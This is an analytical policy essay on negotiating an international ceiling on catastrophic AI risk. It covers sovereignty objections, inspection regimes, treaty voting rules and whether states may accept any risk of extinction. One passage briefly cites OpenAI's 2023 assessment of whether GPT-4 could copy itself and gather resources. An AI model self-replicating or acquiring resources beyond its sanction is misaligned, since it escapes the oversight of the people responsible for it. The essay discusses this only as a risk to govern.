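The American refusal to submit to a UN body is the best-known appeal to sovereignty against a negotiated limit, but governments invoke sovereignty for several different worries that need separate answers. Some want to choose the risks their own people bear, and some do not want foreigners or experts to decide matters of national security. Others fear that inspectors would learn their secrets, or that the leading powers would write a limit that keeps everyone else out of the technology.

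### Choosing the risks one's own people bear

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the way to a flourishing future with AI lies partly in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also lists "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he says endanger progress. Russia, which supports a UN role in AI, called at the same meeting for talks based on respect for state sovereignty. Small states have made similar arguments. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported.

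The sovereignty objection is a good argument about harms that stay within a country. A government that lets an unreliable AI system mark school exams mainly harms its own pupils, and other states have no more reason to interfere with that than with how it manages its drinking water. Negotiators should leave such risks to national law.

Catastrophic risk crosses borders. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a pathogen made with an American model killed people evenly around the world, about 96% of the dead would be foreigners. For a Chinese model, the figure would be about 83%.

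International law already restricts a state's freedom to endanger its neighbours. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land in the United States. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, drafted articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which describes frontier AI fairly well. But they apply only to harm through physical consequences, so a pathogen would probably count and a cyberattack might not. They are not a treaty and give no figure for a tolerable risk.

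Without a joint limit, most governments cannot decide how much AI risk their people face anyway, because developers abroad decide it for them. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that a few places develop the models but the risks can travel anywhere. He added that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council in 2025 against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies or their models.

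### Letting outsiders decide on national security

Kratsios repeated the American rejection of global governance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, this time objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. An American commentary, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, had put his earlier message more bluntly, saying that the UN will not dictate American policy on AI. Russia's representative told the Security Council that Western states are over-represented there, asked who would decide what counts as responsible use of AI, and predicted that a small group of countries would decide.

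The standard legal reply comes from a dispute over the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company. In March 1921 the ship arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany, which was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, refused to let it through, although the Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. German lawyers argued that Germany could not give up its rights as a neutral state in advance, because those rights were an essential part of its sovereignty.

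When the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), it accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights. But it held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By this reasoning, the United States would be exercising its sovereignty, not abandoning it, if it signed a limit on AI risk.

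The case is an awkward model of free consent, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war. It also matters to anyone drafting a limit, because the judges said that courts should read a clause restricting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, though not against its plain terms. The International Court of Justice declined in 2009 to apply this as a general rule, but a government accused of breaking a ban on "unacceptable risk" would still argue for the narrowest reading.

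The judgment is a weaker answer to the objection when a treaty lets some body tighten the limit later. When Germany signed in 1919, the treaty already stated its obligations over the canal. Suppose instead that a state signs a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year and an expert council later lowers it to 1 in 100,000. The state agreed to the procedure but never to the lower limit, which might force it to switch off models that its hospitals or army rely on. This is a real loss of control, even though the state accepted the procedure voluntarily.

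Finke thinks governments would be less likely to sign if a council of experts, whose view of the risk might differ from theirs, decided when to relax a limit on training computation. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second among the qualities that a condition for relaxing the limit should have, behind accuracy but ahead of verifiability. This is partly because governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and partly because a state that has given up too much freedom is more likely to break the agreement. Finke's plan leaves the final decision on the conditions to the states.

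Finke also expects governments to care less about sovereignty as they become more afraid. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war, and a few years later states agreed to unprecedented international inspection in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the treaty requires those inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence that the United States or China would let outsiders control their most advanced AI.

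Some governments seem less worried. Gill said that by November, 32 states had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, up from 20 in September. But the signatories are only asking UN members to explore a new institution, which members can do without giving up any sovereignty.

### Inspectors and secrets

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers fear leaks when outside testers ask to see training data or a model's internal workings. Trump has said he does not want to share American technology with China. Governments made the same complaint about arms inspections. In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed an American plan for mutual aerial inspection as an espionage plot. Such suspicions are sometimes correct. In 1999 American officials told reporters that spies had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons.

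Arms-control negotiators responded with managed access, which lets inspectors see enough to check compliance without seeing everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the most detailed rules, for surprise inspections that one state can demand of another. The inspected state may:

- remove confidential papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers;
- have inspectors pick a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
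- restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that withholds access to something during a challenge inspection must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. It cannot block the inspection alone, because that takes a three-quarters majority of the convention's executive council.

Under an additional agreement with the IAEA, a state can arrange managed access for nuclear inspectors to protect commercial secrets, provided that the inspectors can still do their work. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts also designed instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a red or green light, but never put them into regular use.

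How well this would work for AI depends on the form of the limit. Under a compute threshold, inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code. Under a capability threshold, they would have to test the model, but they could do so inside a sealed computing environment that reported only whether it passed. Under a probability ceiling, they would need far more information, including details of the safeguards and intelligence about likely attackers.

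Managed access does not remove all the danger, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, while an inspector who glimpses part of a chemical plant learns only part of a process. The strictest inspections are also untested. No state demanded a surprise inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The secrecy objection is therefore strong against examining military models but weak against counting chips in commercial data centres.

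### Keeping other countries out of the technology

At the Security Council in 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of "coercion or technological monopoly". Somalia's president warned of dependency and "digital colonialism", and China's delegate criticised countries that restrict access to their technology. They were worried about who writes the rules for AI in general. They were not objecting to a limit on catastrophic risk, since nobody had proposed one to the Council, but a limit negotiated between Washington and Beijing would add to their worry.

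The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India has always refused to sign it and calls it discriminatory. A limit on training computation could divide countries in a similar way. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running their existing large models, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent. Emmanuel Macron's proposal to make acceptance of the Paris Call a condition of market access would also bind companies from countries that had no part in writing the Call.

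Poorer states have been fairly clear about what they want instead. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies access to AI technology as the recurring theme of states' statements at the Geneva Dialogue in July. In written submissions before that meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Several governments have made more specific requests:

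- Sierra Leone asked the Security Council for technology transfer, training and fair access.
- Algeria complained there that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data.
- India wants a meaningful role for developing countries in shaping the rules, and help to fill the gaps in capacity that keep them from playing one (NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue*).
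- Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

States could meet much of this within a limit. Hospitals and universities could use a regional pool long before it was large enough to train a frontier model. Help with evaluation matters even more, because a government that cannot test a model has to take someone else's word for its safety. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, describe regulators in Southeast Asia in this position, and ask for trained auditors, testing tools and evaluations in local languages. The UN now supports 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and António Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity, WAM reported.

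Votes would help only if poorer states could use them to change or block a rule. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a good model. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds majority, but that majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the other countries that vote. A fund pays developing countries' costs of complying, and the two groups have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee.

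These arrangements would not satisfy a country that wants to build its own frontier models. An effective limit has to stop newcomers as well as the present leaders, and a country that depends on foreign models can lose access to them. TechCentral.ie reports Mottley's argument that countries need local AI to safeguard their sovereignty. That is a reason to restrict only the most dangerous systems, and to hold the leading countries to the same limit.

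### Opt-outs, vetoes and majority votes

Delegating future decisions is the hardest part of the sovereignty objection to answer, and how much control a state loses by it depends on the voting rule. States could let each government opt out of a tighter limit, as governments can in aviation by filing a difference. Alternatively, they could give each government a veto over any change to the limit, or let a majority bind everyone.

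In an invented example, two leading countries each create a catastrophe risk of 4 in 100,000 a year, and all other countries together create 2 in 100,000, for a world total of 1 in 10,000. States propose that every country cut its risk by four-fifths, and one of the leading countries objects.

| Rule | What each state gives up | World risk after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Very little, since it can refuse any change | About 1 in 19,000 a year |
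| National veto | The freedom to abandon what it has already accepted | 1 in 10,000 |
| Binding majority, and the objector obeys | Control over future limits | 1 in 50,000 |
| Binding majority, but the objector leaves and its risk triples | Nothing for the objector; control over future limits for the rest | About 1 in 7,600 |

A binding majority gives the most protection if every country obeys and the least if a leading country withdraws. The opt-out does better than the veto here, but its advantage depends mostly on the other leading country making the cut even though its rival refuses. If both refused, the world's risk would be about 1 in 12,000, only slightly lower than under a veto. A veto adds protection when the proposal is to loosen the limit, because a single cautious government can keep the stricter rule in force.

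States have occasionally agreed to be bound by majority votes on technical matters. Under the Montreal Protocol, a tighter limit binds even the members that voted against it, though in practice members have decided by consensus. A majority can tighten limits only on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

An AI agreement could contain a similar restriction. States might agree unanimously on a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year and let a majority lower it to 1 in 20,000, but no further without a new treaty. Each government would then know, before signing, the strictest limit others could impose on it. A right to withdraw after several months' notice would further reduce the loss of sovereignty, but would also make it easier for a leading country to leave when the limit began to restrain it.

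## Whether negotiation would produce a weak limit

A government that can refuse or leave an agreement can demand a looser limit as a condition of taking part. Critics of a negotiated limit therefore expect it to settle at whatever the least cautious government will accept. Such a limit might not reduce risk, and could increase it if stricter governments relaxed their own rules to match.

### The law of the least ambitious program

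In a 1980 book on fisheries, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal wrote that where all the significant parties have to agree, and they judge a measure only on its merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz write that Underdal assumed states decide unanimously, act on the consequences they expect, and care only about their own gains and losses.

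Unanimity is common even where the rules do not require it. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules states used in practice.

Suppose that five states negotiate a ceiling on the yearly risk of catastrophe that each may let its AI developers create. The strictest ceiling that State A would accept is 1 in a million. For B it is 1 in 100,000, for C 1 in 10,000, for D 1 in 1,000 and for E 1 in 100. Each would also accept a looser ceiling. If all five must consent, the strictest possible result is 1 in 100. A, B and C could adopt the median position, 1 in 10,000, by majority vote, but D and E would then have to obey a rule they had rejected. If E stays out, the other four can agree on 1 in 1,000.

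The table shows the approximate world total if every member uses its whole allowance.

| Outcome | Ceiling for each member | World risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 10⁻² | 5% |
| A majority adopts the median and all obey | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05% |
| Four agree, and E creates a risk of 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.4% |
| Four agree, and E creates a risk of 10% | 10⁻³ | 10.4% |

The four-state agreement gives a lower total risk than the unanimous one as long as E's own risk stays below 4.6% a year. But the world's safety then depends mainly on E, which has made no commitment.

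Underdal later added that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States. Most countries have no company near the frontier of AI, so an agreement would lose little without them, and negotiators could refuse their demands for a looser limit. Negotiators could not refuse such demands from the United States or China, so the limit would depend on which of the two was less willing to accept a strict one. At present that is probably the United States.

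Rivalry could make the limit weaker than Underdal's law predicts, because Underdal assumes that states do not care what others gain. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American officials might reject a limit that would make Americans safer if they thought it would help China close that gap, and Chinese officials might reject one that preserved it.

The law also has exceptions. In the 1980s Britain was the member of the European Community least willing to cut pollution from large power plants, and it had a veto. Other members compensated the governments that had sided with Britain. This left Britain isolated, and it gave in.

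The order of voting can also affect the limit. Suppose one state wants a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and another wants 1 in 1,000, but both prefer either figure to no limit. If they vote on 1 in 1,000 first, the stricter state can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept 1 in 10,000 rather than have no limit. This works only if neither state can credibly threaten to leave the talks, and the United States could credibly make that threat.

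### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

Even states that want a strict limit may prefer to let others bear the burden. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises the economist Scott Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would have either many signatories who promised very little or a few who promised a lot.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Ten states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so gives up 2.5 units, but the added safety is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states, including itself. A state that stays out of the treaty loses 0.5 units through damage to its reputation. Finke expects this damage to be the main reason to comply if states cannot shut down one another's AI.

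If all ten states join, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. A state that leaves still benefits from the other nine's restraint and gains 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so it leaves, and others follow until three members remain. If one of those three left, the last two would lose more from restraint than they gained, so they would give it up too.

Now suppose the treaty requires only a fifth as much, with a fifth of the costs and benefits. Each of the ten members gains 1.5, while a state that left would gain 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so all ten stay.

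| Treaty | Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, if nobody left | 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |
| Strict, after states leave | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19 |
| A fifth as strict | 10 | 1.5 | – | 15 |

In this example, the strict treaty with three members does slightly more good than the mild one with ten. A treaty 30% as strict would do better than both, because all ten members would stay and the total would be 22.5. Barrett (2002) argues more generally that countries often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even though it requires less of each.

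The example treats all states alike, but only a few countries have leading frontier AI developers. A treaty among those countries would cover most of the present risk, which is an advantage over climate change, where emissions come from everywhere. However, one developer outside an AI treaty could cause the whole catastrophe, while a country with 5% of the world's emissions cannot undo everyone else's cuts.

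*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns that the powerful states leading in AI may also be the most averse to global rules. An international body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Its example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a difficult vote in the Senate. The United States has since left the agreement twice, so the concession did not secure lasting participation.

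### How a weak limit could make things worse

If each of the five states in the earlier example already held its developers to the strictest ceiling it would accept, the world's risk before the agreement would be about 1.1% a year, nine-tenths of it from E. If the other four then relaxed their rules to the agreed 1 in 100, the total would rise to 5%.

Trade law can push governments in this direction. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. Codex standards are voluntary, and the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with the hormones. But the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires a member with stricter food rules than Codex to support them with a scientific risk assessment. In 1998 its appeal judges found that the EU had not done so. The EU kept its ban, and the United States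 and Canada imposed tariffs in retaliation. A government that refused a foreign AI model that met the international ceiling might face a similar complaint, and it would struggle to prove that the model was too dangerous.

Companies could also treat the ceiling as a target. The British nuclear scheme includes a duty to keep reducing risk even when it is already below the limit. Without such a duty, a developer with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have no legal reason to refuse a profitable change that raises it to a permitted 1 in 10,000.

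The Kyoto Protocol allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990, although Russian industry had since shrunk and was emitting far less. Russia could sell the unused allowance to countries that wanted to emit more, which made a loose limit worth money. If states could trade shares of a world ceiling on AI risk, a cautious country's unused share could likewise allow another country to take more risk.

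### Treaty designs that resist dilution

States can protect stricter national rules by making the limit a minimum standard. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its members take "more stringent measures" than it requires. The EU used this freedom to phase out CFCs a year before the treaty's 1996 deadline. An AI agreement would also have to override trade rules, so that a stricter government could exclude a model without first winning a case at the WTO. Even then, a minimum standard would not protect people from foreign developers, because E's 1% risk would remain even if states A to D reduced their own to zero.

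Negotiators can also delay a treaty's entry into force until the important states have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A government could therefore promise cuts without fearing that most of its competitors would carry on as before.

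For AI, the closest equivalent to consumption might be a country's share of advanced chips. But if the United States had 70% of them, a two-thirds rule could bring the treaty into force without China. Naming the states that must ratify would be safer, but the list should be short because each named state gains a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. This design helps with governments that fear being bound before their rivals, but it would not persuade a government that dislikes the limit itself.

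Scheduled tightening relies on governments being more willing to accept strict rules that start later than ones that start now. The first timetable of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required cuts to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, together accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Members later sped up the schedule, requiring most of them to reach 25% in 1994 and zero, apart from essential uses, in 1996.

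An automatic cut shifts the burden of winning a vote to those who want a looser limit. Hovi and Sprinz describe the same reversal in the UN sanctions on Iraq. In 1990 any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them.

A schedule for AI would work only if it limited something inspectors can measure. Officials could count CFCs in tonnes, but a government might meet a tighter probability ceiling just by revising its estimate. Scheduled tightening would therefore suit a compute threshold or a required safety margin better than a probability ceiling.

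The first few years also matter more than they did for ozone, because the ozone layer can recover from a slow start but deaths in an AI catastrophe are irreversible. Suppose a world ceiling starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and falls to 1 in 10,000 after five years. The permitted risk over 20 years is about 0.65%, compared with 2% if the ceiling never fell, but about three-quarters of that 0.65% comes in the first five years. The starting figure therefore has to be fairly strict.

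### A small group that agrees first

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 other countries signed within months. The three governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty did not cover them. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty still prevented a great deal of fallout, but an AI treaty with two such holdouts would be much less reassuring.

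*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a coalition that starts small can become large over time. For this to happen, members usually need some way to reward joining or penalise staying out. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tightening Kyoto's overly generous limits would not be enough unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but he doubts that severe ones would be credible or legitimate.

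Enforcing participation is also harder to agree on than enforcing compliance, according to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a gentler proposal, in which members of an AI convention would get market access and a share of the technology's benefits. The United States and China could together make this offer attractive, because they have the chips, the models and two of the largest markets.

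The United States and China would first have to agree with each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to permit talks, The Straits Times reported. But Chris McGuire, a former security official, says cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

The two governments might achieve more by negotiating separate but linked agreements on different AI risks, as Barrett recommends for different gases in climate change. A government that wants no limit on its AI's hacking skills might accept a strict one on help with pathogens, because a pandemic could kill its own people too. If a single treaty covered both, the government's reluctance to limit hacking could weaken the rule on pathogens.

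### Whether a weak limit is better than none

Supporters can reply that even a loose limit would be better than having none, as now. According to Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), Barrett considers a treaty a failure if it achieves little more than would have happened without it. Whether a loose limit on AI risk would pass that test depends on how dangerous AI is. Dario Amodei's estimate comes to about 2.8% a year if spread over ten years. If most of that risk came from one country's developers, they would exceed even the limit of 1 in 100 that state E demanded. If the risk is nearer 1 in 20,000 a year, as the superforecasters' estimate for extinction implies, that limit would change nothing.

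The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a modest start can lead to a strong limit. Its members first planned to halve CFCs, and within a decade they had nearly eliminated them. They had advantages that AI negotiators lack, including clear measurements of the damage and substitutes that industry could sell. By contrast, the negotiators of a plan to protect the Mediterranean reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

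The Montreal Protocol began with binding cuts, fixed dates and a procedure for making the cuts deeper. An AI agreement with those features would probably be worth having even if it at first allowed a risk as high as 1 in 1,000 a year, provided states could keep stricter rules of their own. A promise to keep the risk "acceptable", as vague as the summit texts since 2023, could be worse than no agreement, because it would let governments claim they had dealt with the problem.

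## Whether states may agree to any risk of extinction

Even a strict ceiling on AI risk permits some chance of catastrophe, including human extinction unless states treat it separately. Some critics think no government has the right to agree to any risk of extinction, however small.

### The case against agreeing on a number

Ordinary safety limits rely on people surviving mistakes. WHO was able to tighten its arsenic limit when evidence of harm grew, and a court can make a company pay the people it has injured. After extinction, nobody could lower the limit, punish the developer or receive compensation.

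The people at risk have not consented. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge as it opens, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. The driver at least asks them, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. A treaty would be an improvement, because governments would decide on behalf of their citizens. But many governments do not answer to voters, people in states that refused to sign would face the risk anyway, and nobody can ask future generations.

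Häggström accepts that consent cannot work here as it does in medicine, where each patient may refuse. Giving everyone on Earth a veto would let one person stop any large project, but without vetoes some people must bear a risk they rejected. He would settle for democratic consent, and in *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. Even a 60% majority would leave more than 3 billion people exposed without their agreement.

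An official number could also give developers an excuse. Today, a company that creates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone must defend that choice itself. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, it could say that the world's governments had approved the risk.

Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason for a very low ceiling but does not show that the ceiling must be zero. The arguments about consent and official approval do support a ceiling of zero, because they apply to a risk of 1 in a billion as well as to 1 in 100.

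### Prohibition until safety is shown

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo. A campaign's poll is weak evidence of how people would vote after hearing the case against a ban.

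Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want states to adopt a more sweeping ban, covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises their forecast. Soares argues that humanity would get no second attempt if the first superintelligence went wrong, according to the notes to the Future of Life Institute interview *Why building superintelligence means human extinction (with Nate Soares)*.

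Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge, so they do not need to claim that tiny risks are intolerable. If they are right, even a risk ceiling as loose as 1 in 100 would forbid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they also seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Someone would then have to decide that the remaining risk was low enough.

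Both proposals are about superintelligence. States that adopted either would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate from less capable systems, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Whether "until shown safe" contains a number

Scientists cannot show that the probability of extinction is zero, so a ban that ends when they agree on safety will end with some risk remaining. One scientist might call a system safe if the probability of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and another only if it is 1 in a billion. The Statement does not specify how low the probability must be.

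Experts can use reassuring words loosely when they describe catastrophic risks. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One team of physicists used the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays to calculate upper bounds on the risk. On some assumptions, these were roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 over the collider's ten-year life. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that the team wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that the true risk was zero, but the weaker bound alone did not rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

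Supporters of prohibition could answer by pointing to criminal courts, which convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and are known to send some innocent people to prison. Yet no law permits the imprisonment of innocent people, and a parliament that announced a tolerable rate of wrongful convictions would seem to be permitting it. A treaty could similarly forbid anyone to endanger humanity and separately specify how much evidence of safety a developer needs, so that a developer that met the standard could not claim a right to risk everyone's lives.

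This answers the worry about official approval well, but it does not make anyone safer. If the required evidence leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, people face the same danger as under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. States that set a ceiling could get much of the same benefit by adding that risks below it are not automatically lawful and that developers must keep reducing them.

### What happens without a number

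Häggström argues that no activity is free of extinction risk. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war, so even crossing a street has some minute chance of leading to a global catastrophe. He would not object to an AI model with a 10^−30 chance of ending civilisation. Even a mathematical proof of safety would leave some risk, because a proof can contain a mistake. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent calls even a 1 in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" for an argument meant to rule out a global catastrophe.

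This argument defeats a rule against every activity that carries any risk of extinction, but not a ban on one technology. Unlike crossing streets, building superintelligence is optional. Supporters of a risk ceiling therefore also have to show that the benefits of AI justify some risk, or that states would not uphold a ban.

They next argue that if states refuse to choose a number, somebody else will accept a risk without stating it. The physicists who studied whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely but wanted further work, and the test went ahead. Arthur Compton later gave a figure of about three in a million, but the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, called for more research and released the model. Häggström notes how similar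 the two cases are. In neither did the people in charge say beforehand what probability of disaster they would accept.

Unusually, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named his own limit. He would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, because he hopes AI would protect people from other dangers. At today's population, a 2% risk equals 164 million expected deaths. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

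Critics of an official risk ceiling can reply that risking extinction is wrong whether developers do it privately or states approve it. That position is consistent, but it protects no one unless states agree on a ban. The argument about unstated risks is strong if the realistic alternative to a ceiling is leaving the choice to developers, but weak if the alternative is a ban that states would keep.

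The collider dispute also shows how a published figure can help critics expose a bad argument. A second team had put the risk below 1 in 50 million, a bound it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. After his criticism, the first team removed its reassurances from its paper. But as far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought fresh authorisation, and the experiments went ahead. Kent had no agreed limit to hold the laboratory to. He therefore recommends agreeing on limits well before any risky experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

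### Expected deaths

The same multiplication gives a rough idea of what different ceilings would mean for the 8.2 billion people alive today:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's ceiling) | 82 |
| 1 in 10^15 (Kent's comparison with radiation rules) | 0.000008 |

Kent derived the last figure from British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. If killing 6 billion people is at least proportionally worse, the limit must be about a billion times lower. The same rules contain a looser maximum of 1 in 100,000, which would give 1 in 10^14. Either limit would be at least a million times stricter than Russell's.

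Many people think expected deaths understate the loss. If 8,200 people die, the rest of humanity survives, but extinction would also end every culture and prevent all future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If they count as much as people alive now, a 1 in a million risk is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than a million times the figure in the table.

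Kent suggests a test of whether one accepts this. Suppose a disaster killed almost everyone but left the Earth habitable. Anyone who thinks that killing the last few survivors as well would be far worse probably gives great weight to future people, while someone who sees little difference will reject the larger figure.

Others object to the multiplication itself. The physicist who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. In the remark Kent quotes, he gave no better way to compare risks, but the method does break down at the extremes. Some of Bostrom's estimates of the future population are so large that even a 10^−30 risk would mean trillions of expected deaths, and by that reasoning nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström therefore gives the calculation serious weight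 without letting it decide the matter. Negotiators could likewise use expected deaths to compare ceilings, but not as a full measure of how bad extinction would be.

### Whether natural risks justify adding to them

Russell compares his ceiling with the danger from asteroids, and others argue more generally that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than those people already face. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how large the natural risk could be, given how long humans have survived. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

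e^(−μt).

Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a 1 in a million chance of surviving that long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival would have been 10%. Applying the same 10% test to the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year.

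This record could be misleading because only a species that has survived can examine it. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied the simplest correction they tried for this, the bounds less than doubled. The record could be almost worthless as evidence under an extreme model in which humans need a fixed and very long time to develop science, but the researchers consider that model implausible.

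An AI ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would be higher than even the loosest of these bounds on all natural risks combined. The true natural risk could also be far below its upper bound. If it were 1 in 100 million a year, AI risk at a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 would make extinction more than 100 times as likely.

Even an accurate estimate of the natural extinction risk would not justify adding to that risk. A factory cannot defend poisoning a town by showing that heart disease kills more people there. If ten technologies each used an allowance equal to the natural risk, the total would be 11 times the natural level.

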